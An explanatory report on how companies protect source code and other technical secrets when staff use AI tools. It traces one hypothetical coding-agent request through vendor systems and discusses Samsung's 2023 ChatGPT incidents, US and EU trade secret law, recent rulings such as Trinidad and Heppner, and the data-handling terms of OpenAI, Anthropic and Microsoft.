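# How companies keep confidential technical information safe when they build products with AI tools

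## How confidential information passes through an AI tool

Most of the AI tools that engineers use at work, from chatbots to coding assistants, rely on another company's computers. An engineer who pastes source code into one of them sends it to the supplier's servers, and copies may remain at several points on the way there and back. Companies that want to protect their technical secrets try to control those copies by setting rules on which staff may use which tools, signing contracts that restrict the supplier, and choosing technical arrangements that limit who can read or keep the material.

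A vendor is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, that supplies an AI tool or model. A customer is a company whose staff use the tool under a contract. Customer content means the prompts, files and other inputs that the customer sends and the outputs it receives. Vendors treat it differently from metadata, which is data about use (who, when, how much, which features) that does not include customer content. An engineer would not always draw the line between the two where vendors do. OpenAI's developer documentation lists a "structured output schema" among the data that contains no customer content. A schema is a template of named fields that a programmer asks the model to fill in, and a field name can easily describe a feature the customer has not disclosed.

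### What there is to protect

A product team's confidential material includes source code, design files such as circuit layouts and mechanical drawings, test results, plans for unreleased products, supplier prices and contract terms. It also includes credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to prove their identity to each other. A company can replace a leaked credential within the hour, unlike a leaked design, but until it does, anyone who has the credential can access everything it protects. Employers commonly sort their information into classes, and a single project folder often contains all of them. *Everyone’s using AI at work. Here’s how companies can keep data safe* (Goldman, 2025) gives a typical set: public, internal-only, confidential and highly restricted.

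AI developers have the same kinds of secrets, plus model weights, training data and system prompts. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with a full copy can run the model. Training data is the material the model learned from. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer places before what the user types.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an analysis of some 858,000 events from data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive material leaving a company and warns, redacts or blocks. Source code was the most common type of data that staff sent to outside AI models, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documentation appeared in 3.2% of the policy violations. The figures cover only what the software caught at companies that use it,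 so they are a better guide to the mix of material than to the total.

### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a sensor company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in an unreleased product's firmware (the software inside the device). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a browser or a code repository. The project folder also holds a supplier's specifications for one of the chips. The company received these specifications under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits who may see certain information and how they may use it. The engineer's request does not mention the specifications.

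The request starts on the engineer's laptop. According to *Data usage*, Anthropic's documentation on data handling for its coding agent Claude Code, the program runs locally and sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. The model cannot open files itself. It instructs the program on the laptop to open a file, and the program sends the contents with the next request. A repair may take dozens of such rounds, in which case the engineer's typing is a small part of the customer content. If the agent opens a supplier's specifications to check a value, their contents are also sent outside the company.

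Claude Code also stores plain-text transcripts of its sessions on the engineer's laptop so that the engineer can resume work. It keeps them for 30 days unless someone changes the setting. Malware or an administrator with access to the laptop could read them. The employer can also turn on a tracing feature, off by default, that links each prompt to the model requests and tool actions it triggers. Claude Code sends Anthropic metadata such as speed and reliability, but this doesn't include code or file paths. However, if an engineer uses the feedback command to report a bad answer, Anthropic receives the full conversation history, including code. Employers can disable this command.

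Some companies route this traffic through a gateway, their own server between staff and the vendor, which can log, filter or block requests. Encryption protects requests from eavesdroppers on the network, but a gateway has to decrypt them to inspect their content. The employer's security staff could then read them too, which is usually intended.

The first machine to receive a request on the vendor's side may belong to another company. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's US and European regional addresses, and does so within the region. Cloudflare is a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles customer content on the vendor's behalf. OpenAI's July 2026 list of subprocessors also includes Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cerebras under cloud infrastructure. Anthropic also rents from several cloud providers,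 and its *Where are your servers located?* says that business customers' traffic may go to the US, Europe, Asia or Australia unless they arrange otherwise.

Commercial models compute on unencrypted text, so the firmware and the specifications are readable in the memory of the machine that produces the answer, even if the vendor encrypts its disks. No person needs to look at them there. Answering a request does not change the model's weights. The model would learn something lasting from the firmware only if the vendor kept the content and later trained on it, which is a separate decision.

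Other software may read the same text. OpenAI reserves the right to run any business data through automated classifiers and safety tools, according to the version of its enterprise privacy page that the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. Classifiers are programs that score content, for instance for signs of misuse.

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of stored data. An abuse-monitoring log is a record of requests that the vendor keeps for a time to detect and investigate misuse. It may contain prompts, responses and classifier scores. Application state is data the vendor stores to make a feature work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. Deleting a saved conversation does not necessarily delete its contents from the abuse-monitoring log.

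According to the page that ConductAtlas captured, OpenAI limits access to stored API data (data that arrives through its programming interface) to specialised outside contractors and to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. OpenAI's list of contractors includes TaskUs and Accenture, which provide customer support and moderate content. OpenAI may send them samples of customer content that its models have flagged as breaking its policies. Sensor firmware would seldom look like misuse, but code that deals with encryption or gets past a lock might. OpenAI says that the moderation platform keeps the samples only during the review. Support staff see what the customer chooses to share in a support case.

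Connected tools send the material outside this circle. Agents often reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking a model to services such as an issue tracker or a document store. OpenAI treats remote MCP servers as third parties with their own retention policies. If the sensor maker's agent posts a question about the chip to a connected service, the contract with the model vendor no longer determines who may keep it. What an agent can access depends on its permissions. Jacob DePriest, chief information security officer at the password company 1Password, told Goldman that agents need "credentials, tokens, and identities" to operate effectively.

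The answer comes back through the same machines and, like the question, is customer content. It may repeat the supplier's figures, perhaps in a comment that explains the fix. Once the engineer saves the corrected code to the shared repository, every colleague with access can read that comment, including those whom the NDA does not cover. Others in the company may also be able to read the conversation itself. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace do not automatically see each other's chats, but the workspace owner can export a member's data where that option is available, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. Anthropic gives its business customers a similar right to their staff's conversation histories.

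Claude Code can also run on the web. When it does, Anthropic copies the whole repository to a virtual machine it manages, whereas a local session sends Anthropic only the files the agent opens.

### Ways of getting access

A company can get quite different promises with the same model, depending on how it pays for access. Companies usually buy access in one of four ways, but they can also run a model themselves.

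- A consumer account is one that a person opens in their own name, free or paid. Its terms tend to allow the vendor the most. Anthropic trains on the chats and coding sessions of consumer users who leave the relevant setting on, and in Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* the company advises them to be careful with login credentials and confidential business documents.
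- A business subscription gives staff much the same product under a contract with the employer, which gets administrative controls. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises no training on such data by default.
- An application programming interface (API) lets the customer's own software, or a coding agent, send requests straight to the model. Training is again off by default, as it has been at OpenAI since March 2023, and approved customers can ask for zero data retention, a promise not to keep content after processing, with stated exceptions.
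- A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft may host the model and sell access to it. The provider's terms then matter at least as much as those of the model's developer.
- Self-hosting means running a model on machines the company controls, which requires a model whose weights the company can obtain. No vendor need receive the prompts.

Which account an engineer signs in with determines whether consumer or commercial terms apply, even when the program is identical. In Claude Code, for example, a personal subscription falls under consumer terms, while access through the employer's plan falls under commercial terms. Verizon found, in data ending in November 2025, that 67% of users accessed AI services from their work devices through non-corporate accounts. The employer's contract with a vendor did not apply to those sessions.

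Cloud hosting is the hardest of the five to assess from outside, because the invoice does not show who handles the prompts. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, the model's developer does not receive customer content. AWS's *Data retention* adds that for a few models, at present Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the customer must normally agree to let AWS retain the content and have AWS staff review it. On Microsoft's service, Foundry, the developer's access depends on the model. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs are not available to the developer for the models it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that, for Claude deployments hosted on Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic itself processes the prompts there and may review content that its safety systems flag. The sensor maker could therefore change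 which company can read its firmware by switching models within the same Microsoft account.

A customer can also rent machines and manage them itself, an option between hosting and self-hosting. Microsoft offers this as "managed compute", which puts a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines. The prompts then stay within infrastructure that the customer runs, but the model is still someone else's software. Microsoft warns that it does not scan every model in its catalogue for flaws that could leak data, and it recommends virtual networks as a safeguard.

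### What the sensor maker has to ask

By the time the agent finds the fault and the firmware works, the supplier's specifications have passed through the laptop, perhaps a gateway, and the machines of the vendor and its subprocessors. The company then has five questions to answer.

1. Is this a leak? Nobody has published anything, and possibly no human being outside the company has read a line.
2. What may the vendor keep, in which of its stores, and for how long?
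3. May the vendor learn from it, so that a later model carries some trace of the firmware or the specifications?
4. Who should have had access? The engineer was entitled to read the supplier's file, but it does not follow that the agent was, or the colleagues who later read its output.
5. Where might the agent send the material next, given the tools and credentials it holds?

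## When entering a secret into an AI tool counts as a leak

Whether the sensor maker's firmware has leaked depends on the meaning of the word. People use "leak" for at least four events:

- A company gives a secret to a vendor that has a duty to keep it confidential, usually under a contract. Accountants and contract manufacturers receive secrets on the same footing.
- A company, or one of its staff, gives a secret to a vendor that has no such duty. The vendor may keep the material to itself anyway, but the owner has no promise to enforce.
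- Outsiders see the material, for example because someone posts it on a public website or breaks into the vendor's systems.
- A competitor uses the secret, for example by copying a process into its own product.

Any of these can happen without the others, and the owner's options differ in each case. A company can hold a vendor to a confidentiality contract, but without one it can only ask the vendor to delete the material. Nobody can reliably remove a file from the public web. To win damages from a competitor for using a secret, a company has to prove the use, which is hard even when former staff have taken something. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to steal source code. Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) that in June 2026 federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for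 the second time, because asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The law firm Beck Reed Riden adds in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that xAI never alleged that OpenAI had received or incorporated the stolen material.

### Samsung's three incidents

The best-known case of staff giving secrets to an AI tool happened at Samsung Electronics in March 2023. Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces for fear of leaks. On 11 March its chip division, Device Solutions, lifted the block, while Device Experience, which makes phones and home appliances, kept it. Device Solutions told its staff to be careful about information security and not to enter private information.

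Samsung identified three incidents within 20 days, according to *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), the Korean magazine report that broke the story. One employee got an error in a program that downloads data from a database of semiconductor equipment measurements, pasted the program's entire source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. A second employee pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and yield (the share of chips that work) and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and gave the transcript to ChatGPT to write up as minutes. Samsung listed this third incident as a leak of meeting contents to ChatGPT. Jeong mentions no complaint about Clova, although it was also another company's software.

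Samsung responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, roughly a thousand characters of code. Employees could no longer paste in a long program at once, but they could still send it in pieces. The company told staff that it could not retrieve anything they had entered, since the data went to an outside server, and warned that it might block ChatGPT again if there was another incident. It also planned to investigate the employees involved. A Samsung official declined to confirm the incidents to Jeong, so the details come largely from one report. Samsung later acknowledged in a memo that an employee had leaked data to a chatbot, but gave no specifics.

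That memo announced a wider ban. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, reports that Samsung sent it to DX staff on 28 April. It barred them from using ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work, and from entering company information into such tools outside work. But Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, dates the memo to 1 May, and quotes its threat of "disciplinary action up to and including termination of employment". Samsung called the ban temporary. Other large companies in Korea and the US imposed similar bans that spring.

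The formal ban applied to DX, where no incident had been reported. Company officials told Kim that DS, where all three incidents had happened, "significantly" curtailed the use of AI tools but did not ban them entirely. If Jeong is right that DX had never allowed ChatGPT, the memo mainly extended an existing ban to more tools and to what staff did outside work.

For the next three years Samsung restricted outside AI services and steered staff towards its own system, Gauss. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reported that DX would allow all three services alongside Gauss from 12 June 2026, and that the chip division had not yet set a date. On 21 June OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that it would provide ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding agent Codex to all DX staff worldwide and to all Samsung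 Electronics employees in Korea, including chip engineers. By August the chip unit System LSI was using Claude Code, according to *Samsung’s chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development* (Shaik, 2026).

In the 2023 incidents, Samsung employees disclosed information to a vendor that had no duty of confidence. OpenAI did not yet sell a business version of ChatGPT, it told users not to enter sensitive information, and its terms allowed it to train on what they entered. Jeong, Kim and Gordon do not report that anyone outside OpenAI saw the code, or that a competitor used it. The OECD's AI-generated incident database entry, *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools*, classes the episode as a data leak that led directly to harm. The harm listed is mostly Samsung's loss of control over the information, and the entry does not identify any outsider who obtained it.

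Jeong also wrote that the code had become "learning data" for OpenAI. The terms permitted this, but none of the three reports gives evidence that OpenAI trained a model on Samsung's code. Samsung's engineers would have had better terms through OpenAI's API, where training was already off by default and OpenAI normally kept data for 30 days, as CIO Dive explained at the time. Even so, a promise not to train on material doesn't ensure confidentiality, because a vendor could keep that promise and still show the material to someone else.

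A chip engineer who pasted the measurement code into ChatGPT Enterprise today would be giving it to a vendor that has a contract with Samsung. The code would still go to an outside server, and Samsung's own rules might still forbid pasting it, but Samsung could hold the vendor accountable under the contract.

### What the law protects

A company that loses control of a secret may still be able to sue someone who takes or uses it. The main US federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), sets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily learn it by proper means, such as reading patents and trade journals.

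The EU Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets three conditions for a trade secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret. Member states apply these conditions through their national laws.

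Under both laws, information can be a secret even if other people know it. Samsung could show its measurement code to hundreds of employees and contractors without making it generally known, and one more copy at OpenAI would not have changed that. In a US lawsuit, the dispute would probably have been about whether Samsung took reasonable measures to keep the code secret.

Courts judge those measures case by case. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit has held that they depend on the nature of the secret and its context, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*. In that case, the owner of software code alleged that it had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements. This was enough for the suit to go ahead, though at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. According to the National Law Review,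 the measures need not be perfect, but courts judge them as of the date of the alleged misappropriation (the wrongful taking, disclosure or use of a secret). A company therefore cannot rely on a policy it adopted after the disclosure. Samsung could have relied on its March warning to staff, but not on the 1,024-byte limit or the memo.

AI might also weaken legal protection for a secret that nobody has typed into a chatbot. If a model can reconstruct a manufacturing process from published papers, a court could decide that the process is readily ascertainable and no longer qualifies as a trade secret. No reported decision had dealt with this directly by April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026). A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* recalled that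 commentators in the 1990s expected the internet to destroy trade secrets, but it instead raised the standard for protecting them.

### Does typing a secret into an AI tool end its protection?

Some lawyers have compared entering a secret into an AI tool to posting it on the internet. Their argument runs as follows.

1. The vendor is a third party.
2. Disclosing a secret to a third party that has no duty of confidence ends its secrecy.
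3. Therefore a secret typed into an AI tool loses its protection.

The conclusion follows from these two premises only if the vendor also has no duty of confidence, which is true of some accounts but not others.

When an AI tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor is clearly a third party. The argument does not apply to a company that hosts its own model. *Trinidad v. OpenAI* was the first decision to deal directly with trade secrets that a user had entered into a chatbot. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, claimed that OpenAI had copied "protocols and frameworks" that she had developed with ChatGPT, including a companion device and a system of cooperating AI agents. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in January 2026 in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*. The judge found that Trinidad had voluntarily shared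 the information with OpenAI by using ChatGPT in this way. An engineer might object that nobody at the vendor reads most prompts, but that objection did not come up in the case, and the judge did not ask whether any employee had looked at the information.

Trinidad replied that she owned the output under OpenAI's terms, and that she had agreed to those terms only because they were a take-it-or-leave-it contract. Neither argument helped, because owning information does not make it secret, and the judge held that protection under the DTSA depends on the measures the owner took to keep the information secret, whether or not her consent was enforceable as a contract. Trinidad had not alleged that she took any such measures.

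The judge based the premise about third parties with no duty of confidence on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticides. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its products. It argued that when the agency used or disclosed this data, the government was taking its property without compensation. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, but said that owners lose the right if they disclose the secret to people with no obligation to protect it. Although the same agency received all the data, the Court found that Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy only for what it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets.

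*Monsanto* therefore supports the premise about third parties with no duty of confidence, but also shows its limits. Whether a company endangers its secret by sending a file to an AI vendor may depend on the contract, even when the file and the vendor are the same. The law firm Ropes & Gray takes this view in *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), writing that the same information may stay protected in a "closed, contractually controlled environment" but lose protection in an unrestricted public tool.

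The argument that entering a secret into an AI tool counts as a leak is strongest under consumer terms, because the vendor usually doesn't promise to keep the user's content confidential and may reserve broad rights over it. Switching off training removes one of those rights but doesn't add a promise of confidentiality.

*Trinidad* is nevertheless a weak precedent. The judge called it "highly improbable" that Trinidad had made great improvements to ChatGPT as a user, and noted that other courts had dismissed similar suits of hers as frivolous. The order does not examine what OpenAI's terms allowed it to do with her inputs, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges. IPWatchdog overstates the case's significance when it concludes that sharing secrets with a public AI tool without safeguards is "legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world". Trinidad was suing the vendor she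 had given the information to, and did not claim to have protected it. If a chipmaker had entered its code into such a tool and later sued a former engineer for taking the code to a rival, it could point to locked repositories and signed confidentiality agreements, and the code would still be unknown to its other competitors.

The chipmaker is still at risk. If a court finds that an owner did not take reasonable measures, the information is not a trade secret under the DTSA, and both the vendor's and the rival's lawyers can use that finding. In *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law*, Collings (2026) is more cautious than IPWatchdog, writing that entering proprietary information into public tools "may undermine" protection.

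**Enterprise terms.** Entering a secret into an AI tool under a business contract usually doesn't count as a leak, provided that the contract contains a duty of confidence. Anthropic's commercial terms bar the vendor from training on customer data or disclosing it to third parties. IPWatchdog compares these terms to an NDA with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure to protect a secret. It is an open question whether a court would accept an enterprise licence on its own. IPWatchdog thinks it unlikely, since judges will also want to know which employees had access, what the company's policy allowed them to enter and whether they had training.

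IPWatchdog also warns that an opponent could attack the arrangement because Anthropic keeps some information to monitor for abuse, even for customers with zero data retention. This point seems weaker, because consultants also keep files, and that does not stop an NDA from counting as a protective measure. It matters more whether the duty of confidence covers the material the vendor keeps.

**Company policy.** Trinidad entered her own information, but in a company the person who enters a secret is usually an employee, who may be breaking a rule. A company that forbids personal accounts, enforces the rule and provides an approved tool can argue that it took reasonable measures and that one person got around them. A company that knows its staff use personal accounts and does nothing has a much weaker case, and Verizon's figures on non-corporate accounts make it harder to claim ignorance. Samsung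 was between the two in March 2023. It had warned its staff, but it had also let them use the tool even though it knew the vendor might train on whatever they entered.

### Legal privilege

Another ruling, from February 2026, is often discussed alongside *Trinidad* but concerned a different kind of confidentiality. Bradley Heppner, the target of a federal securities fraud investigation, used Claude to analyse his legal position and possible strategies. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. His lawyers argued that two protections barred the government from using them: attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York rejected both arguments. According to HSF Kramer's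 *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026), neither the court nor the parties had found an earlier case on these questions.

Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that a discussion of legal matters between two non-lawyers is not privileged. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect inputs and outputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He rejected the work product argument because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work. Heppner had used the consumer version of Claude, as O'Melveny points out in *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026).

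Only the ruling's reasoning about confidentiality applies to trade secrets. It supports the view that consumer terms impose no duty of confidence on the vendor, whereas a suitable business contract would impose one. Claude would still not be a lawyer under such a contract, so a company can protect its trade secrets in an AI tool and still have no privilege over what its staff discuss there. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the decision as a rule that using AI automatically waives privilege, because Rakoff applied the ordinary tests to particular facts. Rakoff also commented on what the law might protect under different facts, and Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) describes these remarks as more interesting than the ruling.

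A week before Rakoff's written opinion, another federal court ruled the other way on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists as the paired ruling that protected material prepared with AI. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. People generally lose work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, whereas disclosure to almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege. Typing a legal theory into ChatGPT does not disclose it to an opponent. Some lawyers still think Rakoff was right to treat the chatbot as an outsider, and the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* takes that view.

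For an engineering company, the danger often comes after an incident. An engineer who worries that they pasted the wrong file into a chatbot may ask the same chatbot how serious the breach is and who might sue. If the company's lawyers did not request that analysis, the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand it as evidence.

### The firmware and the supplier's specifications

The sensor maker owns its firmware, so it can decide who sees it. If the engineer used the tool under the company's business contract, and that contract includes a duty of confidence, the vendor must keep the firmware confidential. Competitors still don't know the code, and the company has a good argument that it took reasonable measures to protect it, especially if its policy allowed this tool for source code. Calling this a leak would be odd, because the company does much the same each time it sends a design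 to a contract manufacturer.

If the engineer was signed in to a personal account, the company is in roughly the same position as Samsung in March 2023. It may be that nobody outside the vendor has read the firmware, and it probably remains a secret in the everyday sense. But if a competitor later obtains it by other means and the company sues, the competitor's lawyers will ask why an engineer could send it to a vendor with no duty to keep it confidential. The company's answer will depend on the rules, training and technical blocks it had in place when the engineer sent the firmware.

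The supplier's chip specifications are different, because the supplier owns them and has shown them to the sensor maker only under an NDA. That agreement determines whether the sensor maker may share them. Some NDAs allow sharing with contractors who need the material and accept equivalent confidentiality duties, and an AI vendor might qualify. Others name the permitted people or require written consent. In those cases, even the best enterprise contract with the AI vendor doesn't permit the disclosure, because the vendor's promises are to the sensor maker and the supplier hasn't agreed to it. A request that includes both firmware and specifications can therefore be an ordinary business disclosure of the firmware and a breach of contract over the specifications.

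The breach might also count as misappropriation under the DTSA. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Notice of Questions for Hearing* in the xAI case that the Act defines the term in three ways, one of which is wrongful acquisition. The Act also covers disclosure without the owner's consent by someone who knows, or has reason to know, of a duty to keep the information secret. The sensor maker signed the NDA, so it would struggle to deny knowing of that duty. It could argue that the agent opened the file without the engineer asking for it. That argument might affect a claim under the Act, but a company that breaks a contract is normally liable even if it didn't mean to.

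The supplier probably has not lost its trade secret, because the rule in *Monsanto* concerns owners who disclose their own secrets, and the supplier required an NDA. If the specifications became public and competitors generally knew them, they would no longer qualify as a trade secret, however careful the supplier had been. The supplier's main remedy would then be a claim against the sensor maker for the loss.

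## What data-handling contracts promise

If the supplier's specifications leak and the supplier sues, the sensor maker will want to recover its losses from the AI vendor. Its contract with the vendor determines whether it can, and many companies accept such contracts by clicking a button.

An enterprise AI contract usually consists of several documents. The main agreement covers ownership, confidentiality and liability. A data processing addendum (DPA) covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Vendors offer one because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such terms when one company processes personal data for another. Security annexes and product-specific terms supplement these documents.

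These documents sometimes conflict, and vendors rank them differently. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* takes priority over its *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement puts the order form first, then the product terms, then the agreement itself, so a customer that negotiates a special promise should get it into the order form. Microsoft (2025) gives its *Products and Services Data Protection Addendum* priority over the customer's licensing agreement, but product-specific terms override the addendum.

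Vendors also revise their terms. OpenAI has used a newer Services Agreement since January 2026. ConductAtlas' summary of it, *OpenAI Business Terms*, lists the same liability cap and deletion period as the 2025 version. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's changes generally don't affect order forms both sides have already signed, and a Microsoft customer keeps the addendum it started with until it renews.

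### Which data the promises cover

The sensor maker's firmware is highly confidential but contains no names or addresses, so some promises in a DPA may not apply to it. In its current addendum, OpenAI (2025) defines "Customer Data" as personal data that it processes for the customer, although an engineer would expect the phrase to include source code. Microsoft uses the same phrase for everything a customer provides through an online service, including software. Anthropic has one term for all customer data and another for personal data. It promises security measures and deletion for all customer data, but breach notices only for personal data.

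The three companies' procedures compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a breach | Without undue delay; personal data only | Within 48 hours of becoming aware; personal data only | Promptly; all customer data |
| New subprocessors | 30 days to object | 15 days to object | Six months' notice, or 30 days for AI subprocessors |
| Deletion after the contract ends | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within about 180 days |
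| Audit by the customer | At most yearly, where data protection law requires it | Normally at most yearly | Only if Microsoft's own audit reports don't satisfy data protection law |

The first row matters most to an engineering company. If an intruder took only firmware, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms would require the vendor to tell the customer by any deadline. Their confidentiality clauses don't mention breach notices either. A vendor would probably tell its customer anyway, but these clauses don't give the customer a right to be told.

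OpenAI asks more of its suppliers than it promises its customers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require a supplier to report any actual or suspected incident within 48 hours. This duty covers all information the supplier receives from OpenAI, not just personal data. A customer could ask OpenAI for the same wording.

### Ownership and permitted uses

Under all three vendors' terms, the customer keeps ownership of its inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign the customer any rights they have in the outputs. These clauses apply only "as between" vendor and customer, so they can't affect anyone else's property. If Claude repeats the supplier's voltage limits in a code comment, Anthropic can't claim the comment, but the supplier keeps whatever rights it had in the figures. OpenAI adds that other users may receive similar output, and that the customer doesn't own those users' output.

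OpenAI may use customer content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic specifically prohibits itself only from training models on customer content, but its confidentiality clause restricts most other uses. Under that clause, Anthropic may use the content only to exercise its rights and perform its duties under the contract.

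Microsoft's addendum gives the company more latitude. It counts improving a product's quality and reliability as part of providing the product, which could cover a good deal of engineering work. It rules out advertising, user profiling and market research. Microsoft may compile statistics for billing, forecasting and similar purposes without looking at the content.

Feedback clauses are easy to overlook. OpenAI may exploit a customer's feedback "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic may use it without obligation to the customer. Neither company explains what happens when confidential material is attached to feedback, as it can be through Claude Code's feedback command. A customer would argue that attached code is still customer content and only the engineer's complaint is feedback, but disabling the command is simpler than relying on that argument.

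### The duty of confidence

For technical secrets, the confidentiality clause matters more than the DPA. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat all customer content as the customer's confidential information, so an engineer doesn't have to mark each file confidential. The companies may share it only with people who need it and have accepted comparable duties, and they are responsible for any breach by those people. They may also disclose it when the law requires, normally after warning the customer.

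The duty doesn't cover information that becomes public through no fault of the vendor, that the vendor lawfully gets from someone else, or that it develops independently. The last exception could matter to a customer that makes the same kind of software as the vendor. If the vendor released a feature similar to one of the customer's, it could argue that its own engineers had thought of it.

A trade secret can stay valuable for decades, so the customer also needs to know how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. Anthropic lists confidentiality among the clauses that survive the end of the contract. The corresponding list in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement includes payment, intellectual property and liability but omits confidentiality. The same agreement preserves obligations that have already "accrued", which gives a former customer a reasonable argument that OpenAI must still keep the customer's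 secrets. A company with long-lived designs would do better to have the order form state that confidentiality survives the end of the contract.

### The ban on competing models

Vendors use the same contracts to protect their own technology. A competitor could ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. OpenAI therefore forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products. Anthropic forbids them to use its services to build any competing product or service, which includes training competing models. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), its Office terms forbid customers to train AI models on outputs they generate in Office through bots or similar automation. Microsoft added this wording in May 2026 and describes it as a clarification that doesn't change what customers may do.

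The sensor maker doesn't compete with an AI company by selling sensors, but it might use OpenAI's outputs to train a small model that runs inside the sensor and sorts readings into normal and faulty. OpenAI's exception for models that classify data applies only if the customer doesn't distribute them, so it wouldn't cover a model inside a product. The sensor maker would have to argue that a fault detector doesn't compete with OpenAI, which seems right. Anthropic's wording could cause more difficulty for software companies, because an AI vendor competes with more products as it enters new markets.

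### Subprocessors, location and deletion

Customers give Anthropic and OpenAI general permission to use subprocessors, and each company remains liable for what its subprocessors do, within the limits of the main agreement. An Anthropic customer that doesn't object to a new subprocessor within 15 days has consented to it. If the customer objects on reasonable privacy or security grounds, it and Anthropic must look for a solution in good faith. OpenAI's customers have 30 days to object, and if OpenAI and the customer can't agree, either may end the affected service, with a refund of prepaid fees.

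OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) gave customers who subscribed to email updates at least 15 days' notice of a new subprocessor. The current addendum doesn't set a minimum, so a new subprocessor could start work before a customer has decided whether to object.

Microsoft shortened its notice for AI subprocessors from six months to 30 days in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Customers can switch off a new AI subprocessor until at least six months after the notice. They may also terminate without penalty, but if the product belongs to a suite they may have to give up the whole suite, including email and document storage, which few companies would do over one subprocessor.

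Promises about data location often cover storage but not processing. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose among ten storage regions, including South Korea and India, but offers to run its models in the chosen region only if that region is the US or Europe. Microsoft stores and processes data within the EU for certain services, but for others it may process data in any country where it or its subprocessors operate. Anthropic's addendum contains safeguards for sending European personal data abroad, but doesn't require the company to keep data in one place.

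A sensor company should also check its export licences, because the May 2025 agreement bars OpenAI's customers from entering material that needs a government licence for export. Some infrared and navigation sensors fall under export controls, so an engineer might be allowed to discuss one of the company's products with the tool but not another.

When the contract ends, OpenAI and Anthropic delete the customer's content within 30 days unless the law requires them to keep it. Both can also keep some content to deal with misuse, and Anthropic can keep what it needs to resolve a dispute with the customer. Microsoft keeps stored data for 90 days so that the customer can retrieve it, then deletes it within another 90 days.

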